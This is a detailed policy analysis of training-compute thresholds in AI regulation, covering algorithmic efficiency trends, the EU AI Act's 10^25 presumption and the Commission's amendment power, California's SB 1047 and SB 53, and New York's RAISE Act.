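| 9-fold | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.0 years |

If training efficiency improves by more than about 2.15-fold a year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would fall below both the US and European thresholds by 2026.

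Most published estimates are higher than that. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues gives a widely used figure of threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two- to sixfold, and Epoch's forecast cites estimates between 1.8 and 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many benchmarks, has a central estimate of sixfold, or ninefold for frontier models only. But its estimates range from no gain to 50-fold, depending on which family of models it uses to estimate how much extra compute alone improves a score.

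The example assumes a constant rate, but the rate probably varies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. An average over a decade that included such a switch may overstate progress in a decade without one.

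The gain also depends on the size of the training run. The same paper compares an estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with its own result for very small models, which could be as low as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. The worked example moves from a very large run to a much smaller one, so if the newer methods work best at large scale, a developer might need more than 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match the 2023 model. The example is also hypothetical, because no company had released a model of 10^26 operations in 2023.

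Even so, training is clearly becoming more efficient, which also lets developers build more capable models without reaching the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2026 with slightly under 10^26 operations would be as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023, more than five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### GPT-5 and the change in how companies train models

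Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In post-training, the developer refines its behaviour, for example by rewarding correct answers. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Around September 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that the post-training methods behind these models cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance to roughly a tenth. To illustrate, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million and $2 million.

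GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding, although Epoch thinks it very likely used less training compute. Epoch attributes this to pressure from competitors, because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster than it could apply the new methods to one the size of GPT-4.5. If Epoch is right about this, and about its estimate that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, GPT-5 was below 10^26 and California's definition of a frontier model would not include what was then OpenAI's best model.

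GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch noted on 26 September 2025 that most of the state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 by Epoch's estimate. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 three days later. The estimates for any one model could be several times too high or too low, but they suggest that the law's 10^26 threshold already excluded most of the best models of that period when he signed it.

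Larger training runs did not always produce better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people in the industry suspect that xAI had not improved its methods as much as its competitors had.

This may have been a temporary dip. Epoch expected the usual growth to resume once post-training used as much compute as pre-training, because companies could then no longer expand it cheaply. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a rate that could not continue for much more than a year. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. If Epoch was right, the 10^26 threshold will cover more of the leading models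 again, but a legislature or agency could not have known in 2023 that the threshold would miss so many models in the meantime.

### Distillation and compute spent on answers

A developer can also build a capable model from one that already exists. Distillation uses a large model to train a small one, which can be far more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Epoch notes that this makes training compute hard to define, because it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a law that adds it to the total will rarely move a model across the threshold, even if fine-tuning greatly changes what the model can do.

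Developers and users can also improve results after training by using more compute for inference, the stage when a model produces answers. A model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, and so threatens the whole threshold approach. The main limit is that many current techniques plateau, after which more inference doesn't help. But there were already exceptions, including an ARC Prize benchmark result, presented by Ord, in which performance kept improving as inference compute rose 10,000-fold.

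Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how someone uses the model, and a developer could not calculate it before training. The same model could fall below the threshold in a customer service chatbot and above it in a laboratory where it works on one problem for a week. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some smaller systems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also favours including inference in any measure of performance, and notes that a model may need very little extra training to make good use of inference.

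*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI policy researchers, made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. Kumar and Manning summarise their argument as saying that training compute is useful for identifying models that deserve closer attention, and that other evidence should then determine what developers must do. The same year, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes both phrases.

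The first disagreement is about how well compute predicts ability. Large differences in compute still matter when the training methods are similar. tmychow used the eight Llama 3 models Meta released in 2024 to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4 given its extra compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, which would be impossible if the two were unrelated. But Epoch does not use this method for reasoning models, which may have a different relationship between compute and scores, and GPT-5 beat a model that probably used more compute. Compute can therefore separate a model of 10^23 operations from one of 10^26 fairly reliably. It is much worse at ranking models within a factor of ten of each other, as the leading models were in 2025, and Hooker's criticism is right about those models.

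Developers can still estimate compute before training, but this is much harder for outsiders, as Epoch's 22 doubtful cases show. A regulator would therefore need the power to demand records, and a definition that settles questions such as whether to count the compute another model used to produce data. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that companies themselves do not always track exactly how much compute they use.

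The evidence against a permanently fixed number is strong. A first filter can cover too many models, because later tests can release the harmless ones, but a model the filter misses will not reach those tests. The drift towards covering too little is therefore the more serious problem for Heim and Koessler's position, though most of the evidence for that drift consists of estimates and plausible ways to avoid the threshold. None of the works discussed here identifies a model below 10^25 that caused, or could clearly cause, a catastrophe. *Beyond Training* takes the sensible middle position that thresholds remain useful for screening models at the training stage but cannot govern what happens afterwards.

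Updating the US compute threshold would help only if officials first decided what it was for. In October 2023 it was nearly five times the compute of the largest known training run. Keeping that ratio to Grok 4 would raise the threshold to about 2.4 × 10^27 operations today. Keeping it tied to the same level of model ability would lower it to about 3.7 × 10^24, assuming efficiency triples each year. The two figures differ by a factor of about 650, and an agency with the power to change the threshold could defend raising or lowering it.

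## The EU AI Act: a number in the law and a power to change it

The European Commission has been able to change the EU's compute threshold since August 2024, but the threshold is still the 10^25 operations that negotiators agreed in 2023. An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU than in California, because the AI Act also describes in words which models it targets. A company can argue that its model doesn't fit that description despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add models that fall below it.

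The threshold separates two levels of duties. Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, unless it releases the model openly on certain conditions. A company whose model has "systemic risk" must provide this documentation even if it releases the model openly. It must also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

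### The definition and the presumption

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The definition contains no number, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of capability.

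A company cannot easily apply that definition to a model it has not trained yet. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. In Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, the legislators called this an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time" as algorithms and hardware improve.

Until someone adjusts the training-compute threshold, it matches the Act's definition, which is based on the most advanced models, less and less closely. More than 30 models had passed 10^25 floating-point operations by mid-2025, and most of them could not stay among the most advanced in the world for long.

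### A model above the threshold

Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, is well above the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, so the example here is a new model of the same size that a company is planning.

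The provider must estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. Once it knows that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the notice may be due before training has finished. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

The company can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, but it has to supply evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of the notice, taking into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Compute of nearly four times the threshold would count against the company, but it would have a good case if the model were no better than Llama 3 405B, because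 the best models have improved a great deal since 2024.

In the Commission's view, safeguards do not support this argument, because a model with dangerous abilities and good protections still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep managing. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

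### A model below the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Alibaba therefore has the basic duties of a general-purpose model provider, but the law does not presume that the model has systemic risk. Alibaba would still have to track any further training it does, because the Commission treats a developer's later training as part of the same model, and another 2.1 × 10^24 operations would bring it up to the threshold.

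The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters (weights), the size or quality of the training data, the compute used and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The rest of the list, at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, impact on the EU market and the number of registered users.

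Annex XIII sets only one numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Meeting this threshold settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still decide whether the model as a whole is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities. The count may also leave out much of the use of a model like Qwen-2.5, because people can download its weights and run it without registering with Alibaba.

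If the Commission designated Qwen-2.5, the stricter duties would apply as soon as it notified Alibaba. Alibaba could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that had arisen since the decision.

A model below the threshold could in principle also qualify without a designation, because Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities. But the Act leaves the Commission to specify the tests for those capabilities in delegated acts. Until it does, a company must notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or is a substantial modification of a model already classed as having high-impact capabilities. A model that matched the world's best with 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore meet the legal definition without its developer having to tell the Commission.

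### The numbers in the 2025 guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Foo reported in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* that the guidelines were meant to answer complaints from companies about the burden of the Act and to give them more clarity. The guidelines introduced several numbers without amending the Act.

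| Number in the guidelines | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | Indicates that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text |
| One third of the original model's training compute | Indicates when a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties |
| One third of 10^25, or of 10^23 for a model without systemic risk | Replaces the previous test if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute |
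| 30 percent | The margin of error allowed in a company's estimate of its training compute |

The first figure, 10^23 operations, is used to judge whether a model has any duties under this part of the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can do many different tasks, and the preamble mentions a billion parameters. The Commission chose 10^23 operations because training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes that many. The figure is only an indication, so a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose if it could do little else.

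The Commission settled this number quickly. It proposed a lower figure in a public consultation that opened on 22 April 2025 and closed a month later, then published the higher one in July. It raised the figure after deciding that some of its original example models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

The 30 percent margin makes the statutory threshold less precise. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith might actually use 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. It must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25, but near the threshold the outcome may depend on how the company estimates its compute.

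The rules on what compute to count matter more. The preamble includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples that a model produces). Under the guidelines, a company that generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But if it distils a small model from a large one, it need not count the compute that trained the large one. For example, a company might use a model trained with 10^26 operations to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. Even if the smaller model inherits much of the larger one's ability, it stays below the threshold unless the compute used to generate its training data takes the total over.

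Excluding the large model's compute is defensible, because counting it would put almost every model distilled from the large model above the threshold, however weak. The Commission can also designate a dangerous distilled model individually. But the exclusion shows that the Commission can change which models the threshold covers without changing the number, much as the US Department of Energy did when it narrowed the definition of a light bulb.

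Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but not guidelines. The Commission can amend or withdraw guidelines whenever it sees fit, and has said that the list of excluded compute may change. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What the power to amend allows

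Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The word "shall" suggests a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when the duty arises. The Article sets no deadline or review date. The guidelines describe the Commission as "empowered" to adjust the threshold, which suggests that it sees the provision mainly as a permission.

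In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission calls the Act "flexible and future-proof" and gives two examples of parts that can be adapted, the threshold and the list of high-risk uses of AI. The Commission must review the list every year, but the answers mention no such obligation for the threshold.

The Commission's power is otherwise fairly broad. It can raise or lower the compute threshold and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators, so it is less likely than US export officials were to be stuck with a unit of measurement that no longer works. It is less clear that the Commission could drop compute altogether, because the Article refers to amending thresholds and supplementing indicators.

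Article 97 of the AI Act limits the European Commission's power to change the number by delegated act. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about November 2028. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but a delegated act already in force would stay in force.

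Changing the threshold takes four to seven months once a draft is ready, so a draft threshold published in mid-April 2026 could have taken effect between mid-August and mid-November. Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait if both say early that they will not object.

An objection from either Parliament or the Council is enough to block the change. This is a stronger check than the one in the 1998 US export act, where Congress had to pass a law to stop the president raising a limit. It still gives only partial protection against reversal, because a Commission that wanted fewer rules could propose a threshold of 10^28, and the change would take effect if Parliament and the Council did nothing. The requirement to reflect the state of the art would give a court some grounds to strike down such a number. The definition of high-impact capabilities would also remain in the Act, since Article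 51(3) does not allow the Commission to delete it.

### Two years without a new threshold

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's research service ran a pool of experts to give technical advice on how to classify general-purpose models. In October 2025, the Commission published six of their reports, including one on training compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

In February 2026, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) described an internal document that ranked the Commission's work on the Act for the year. The priorities included procedural rules for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. The criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk were among the lower-ranked items. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a legal summary of the same report,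 lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority. According to the summary, it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out finishing the lower-ranked items that year.

A review does not commit the Commission to a change, and in April the Commission had still not promised one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months, as Bertuzzi reported. Parliament and the Council could have changed the number themselves when they amended other parts of the Act that summer. They gave the Commission new delegated powers on other subjects but left Article 51 as it was.

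Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 with the threshold still at its 2023 value. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reported that the Commission had also convened its 60-member scientific panel and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser. The panel can independently alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

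In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the answers in October, according to Arab48's Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI, saying that its rules cover a model's whole life and that the Commission could draw on the 60 experts.

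That is a reasonable defence of the Act as a whole, but it does not justify keeping the threshold at 10^25. The February priorities suggest the more practical reason that the Commission wanted its enforcement procedures ready first. In late November 2026 the Commission's website still gave 10^25, in a text consolidated to 27 July.

### Legal certainty and an unused power

The best argument for leaving the threshold alone is that companies need to know the rules before they spend money. A developer reserves computing power well before it trains a model. If the threshold moved during the training run, the developer could gain or lose duties halfway through. Companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply. Raising the threshold in 2026 might have left those that started early prepared for duties that no longer applied to them, while those that waited would have saved the expense.

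Waiting for a new threshold is more tolerable because a company with an unremarkable model above 10^25 can argue for an exception from the stricter duties in the meantime.

But a company that claims an exception cannot know in advance how the Commission will rank its model, and must comply in the meantime. The procedure also suits unusual cases, and ordinary models above the 10^25 threshold are becoming common. If dozens of companies claim exceptions, the Commission will have to sort models individually, which a better threshold would do automatically.

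Certainty also depends on knowing when a rule might change. Companies know that the Commission can amend the threshold at any time and that governments want it to, but it has no deadline for deciding. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, must review the definition every year but cannot change it. The Center for Data Innovation praises the EU for defining high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models and for letting the Commission amend the threshold. Both features are better than California's on paper, but a fixed review date would have made the power to amend more useful. Legislators could also have required the Commission to publish its reasons whenever it left the threshold unchanged.

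A better reason to hesitate about simply raising the threshold to 10^26 is that, if Epoch's estimates are right, this would have excluded GPT-5 when it was OpenAI's best model. The Commission would have needed to designate such models one by one or have capability tests ready to catch them. It would be sensible to write the tests before raising the threshold. By giving the designation criteria lower priority for 2026, the Commission delayed some of the work that would make a higher threshold safe.

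## California: from an updatable threshold to a fixed one

The European Commission can change its compute threshold but has not done so, whereas California's officials cannot change theirs. The California legislature voted to give officials that power in 2024 and almost did so again in 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, and both began with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

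### SB 1047 and the $100 million floor

In its May 2024 draft, SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer if its developer could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. This capability test would have kept up with more efficient training, but it would have required developers to predict, before training, how their models would compare with older ones.

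By June the bill had dropped its capability test and added a cost threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), to be covered, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud computing prices. To ease fears about the burden on start-ups, the committee's staff stressed that only future legislation could change the $100 million threshold. They also proposed that state officials update the compute threshold from 2027.

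The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it in August, gave the Government Operations Agency the job of updating the compute threshold. The agency had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and a new Board of Frontier Models had to approve them. If the agency adopted no regulation in time, the 10^26 figure would continue to apply until it did. The dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

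That default would have prevented a gap in the law but given nobody a reason to hurry. Under the light bulb backstop, manufacturers faced a stricter rule if the Department of Energy did nothing, whereas SB 1047 would have kept the number from 2023 if the agency did nothing.

The cost floor also limited the agency's power to widen the law's coverage more than its power to narrow it. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the same run would cost about $46 million three years later, and the law would no longer cover it, whatever compute threshold the agency chose. Even a threshold of 10^24 operations would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million. The agency had no comparable limit on raising the threshold. The June version did specify that the definition should apply to the models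 posing the greatest risk, which would have given a court some grounds to reject an absurdly high number.

Governor Newsom's veto message criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism was fair, given the bill's cost floor. He also wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". This objection was weaker, because the bill required a yearly update of its compute threshold. The law he signed a year later has no such requirement.

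### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, came out in June 2025.

The report advised legislators to use compute thresholds, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention. It said no single measure could be enough, and pointed to the EU's list of other criteria and its scientific panel as ways to catch models below the threshold. It also advised legislators to make sure that, whatever measure they chose, someone could update the number and "change the metrics altogether".

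The report also warned against thresholds based on company size. A small company can build an influential and risky model, and it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. A revenue test might also cover very large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

### The Attorney General's power

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 followed the advice on updating. It covered "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and would have let the state's Attorney General redefine the term by regulation from 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave two reasons in its July analysis. More efficient training might reduce the compute needed to build a catastrophically dangerous model, and compute might stop being the best indicator of danger. The Attorney General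 could have replaced the compute threshold with a measure of capability or financial resources.

Any new definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier", and the Attorney General had to consider listed factors, such as how easily a company could tell whether it was covered. If smaller or less advanced companies turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could not extend the law to them and had to send the legislature a proposal instead. A court reviewing a new definition could have relied on an explicit grant of power, a description of the intended targets and a set of criteria.

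The draft did less to protect against the Attorney General neglecting to update the 10^26 figure. The committee's analysis described the update as a requirement, but the bill said only that the Attorney General "may adopt regulations". As in SB 1047, the figure would have stayed in force until a regulation replaced it.

The July draft also applied to more models. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, it had to cover its other general-purpose models in its safety protocol or explain why they posed no serious risk. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI would still have had to account for GPT-5 if any of its earlier models had crossed the threshold, as GPT-4.5 may have done.

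This would have partly made up for the number's weakness. The draft also included a finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier", but the committee's amendments removed it. The committee's examples of frontier models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Epoch placed none of them above 10^26 in mid-2025.

### The September amendments

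Wiener's amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the Attorney General's power and directed the Department of Technology to make annual recommendations to the legislature. They also limited the Act's safety framework and transparency reports to models that had themselves passed 10^26 operations.

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
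| Money threshold | $100 million training cost | none at first, then $100 million annual revenue | $500 million annual revenue, for the stricter duties |
| Who could change the compute threshold from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Attorney General | the legislature |
| If that body did nothing | 10^26 stayed | 10^26 stayed | 10^26 stays |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the removal of the Attorney General's power among a dozen amendments made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gave no separate reason for removing the power. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the weakening of the bill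 to lobbying by the technology industry.

It is hard to tell who wanted this change. The industry letter that the committee printed in September objected to the revenue test, trade secrets, whistleblower protections and penalties. It did not mention the Attorney General's power, but the amendments had already removed that power by then. One reasonable objection would have been that the Attorney General also brings cases under the Act, so the same official would have decided which companies it covered and which to sue. Lawmakers could have met that objection by giving the power to a different agency, as SB 1047 had proposed.

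The legislature was still willing to delegate some decisions. The September bill lets the state's Office of Emergency Services decide, by regulation, which federal laws or guidance are strict enough to stand in for California's rules on reporting incidents.

In July, the sponsors told the committee that the Attorney General's power carried out the working group's advice on updating thresholds. The September version keeps a regular review but removes the power to act on it. The revenue test also went against the working group's advice, and the trade associations quoted the report's warning about company size in their letter. The test does less harm than the letter implied, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue and a model above the 10^26 compute threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model. The compute threshold leaves a more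 serious gap, because a company whose models all stay below it has no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue.

### What the Department of Technology can do

The Act says that the department "shall make recommendations" on three definitions, and it must send them to the legislature in a report. It cannot change any of the definitions itself. They are "frontier model", "frontier developer" (a company that has trained such a model or started to) and "large frontier developer" (one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year). According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must take into account:

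- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply
- how complicated it is to work out whether the law applies
- whether outsiders can check the answer

The department must also match any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of the Act allow. If a federal agency adopted a threshold of 10^27, the department would probably have to recommend it, even if its own evidence supported a lower number.

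According to the committee's September analysis, the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities. But the factors the department must consider mostly favour compute, which a developer can estimate in advance and compare with a single number, although outsiders often cannot check it.

The Act also requires the department to aim the definition of a frontier model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This probably means that the threshold should rise as companies train larger models, although the Act does not specify whether the frontier is measured by compute or ability. The July draft would have required the Attorney General to report on dangerous developers behind the frontier. The enacted section on the department's review has no equivalent requirement, so the department could meet its duties without considering whether a small, efficient model had become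 dangerous.

The California Department of Technology took public comments on the three definitions until the end of May 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature showed nothing filed by early August 2026 under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Even a prompt report would not change the threshold quickly. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. If a bill based on the department's first report followed the same calendar, the new threshold would apply from January 2028. Epoch forecasts that the number of notable models above 10^26 will grow from about 30 to 80 during 2027. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, says that the review makes the definitions adaptable but notes that the legislature must adopt any update.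 The definitions are therefore adaptable only if the legislature regularly finds time for the subject. It has an advantage over Congress here, since it has passed two major bills on frontier AI in two years.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report on how to implement the Act, treats the law's scope as unsettled. It lists which companies the law should cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 expert report.

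### A published framework and no required tests

The Act lets the companies it regulates choose their own tests. Each large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", what it does in response, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it manages models it uses internally. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside standards.

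The definition of catastrophic risk tells companies which dangers to look for. A model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (The July draft originally said 100 people.) The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
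- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The Act does not say how to measure "expert-level" help, or how likely the harm must be. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. What counts as dangerous can therefore change without amendment as more information becomes public. A developer cannot, however, excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives the same instructions.

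SB 1047 did not list specific tests either. It required developers to choose a testing procedure, but it also held them to a standard of reasonable care, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an outside audit every year. SB 53 includes neither the ban nor the audit. According to the September analysis, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and far less for the largest developers.

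A list of required tests would prevent companies from choosing tests that their models were likely to pass, and would let the public compare the results. The committee noted that the reports companies publish about their models vary widely in depth, which can make some models look safer than others when they are not. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that disclosure was better than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also said the Act would stop companies from cutting back their safety programmes to compete.

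But a list in the statute would probably have gone out of date even faster than the compute threshold. Developers can train their models to do well on a published test, and a test that all new models pass, or all fail, is no longer much use. California would also have had little to put on the list. Commenters on the working group's draft report complained that evaluation had no agreed standards and that outside evaluators struggled to get access to models. An agency could have kept a list current, but the legislature was removing an agency's power to update the compute threshold.

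SB 53 instead lets companies update the tests. This is the fastest arrangement, since a company can adopt a better test whenever it finds one, but the company can loosen its framework just as quickly. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and no official has to approve it. The Act therefore prevents a hostile governor from changing the compute threshold but lets developers weaken their own safety tests.

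Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, says that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Besides its audits, the July draft would have helped by requiring companies to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their safety assessments, and to tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The September amendments dropped both disclosure requirements.

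Neither rule would have required the legislature to choose a test or keep one up to date, so both are better suited to a statute than a list of tests. The main objections to them are cost and trade secrets.

The state has since started building a system for outside checks. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, that require AI auditors to register but do not require developers to hire one. Nine days later, he issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year and convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. He could do this by executive order, but he would still need the legislature to change the 10^26 threshold.

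## The same 10^26 line in New York, Illinois, South Korea and federal bills

New York and Illinois have written California's 10^26 threshold into their statutes, and South Korea's government has adopted the same number by presidential decree. Three of the main US federal proposals also use it. These laws and bills differ in who can change the threshold. New York and Illinois need a new act of the legislature to change it, while South Korea's president can sign a new decree. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, a Commerce Department official could raise the threshold but not lower it.

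### New York adopts California's definition

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The version in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average US cloud prices. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used the same two conditions.

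The act also covered distilled models, which compute thresholds usually miss. A smaller model that was trained on a frontier model's outputs and had similar abilities counted as a frontier model itself if its training cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million would buy 5 × 10^24, so the act would have covered distilled models above a twentieth of the main compute threshold.

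The clause affected fewer companies than it seemed to. The act's duties applied only to "large developers", and a company had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models to count as one. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act, because it would not have been a large developer.

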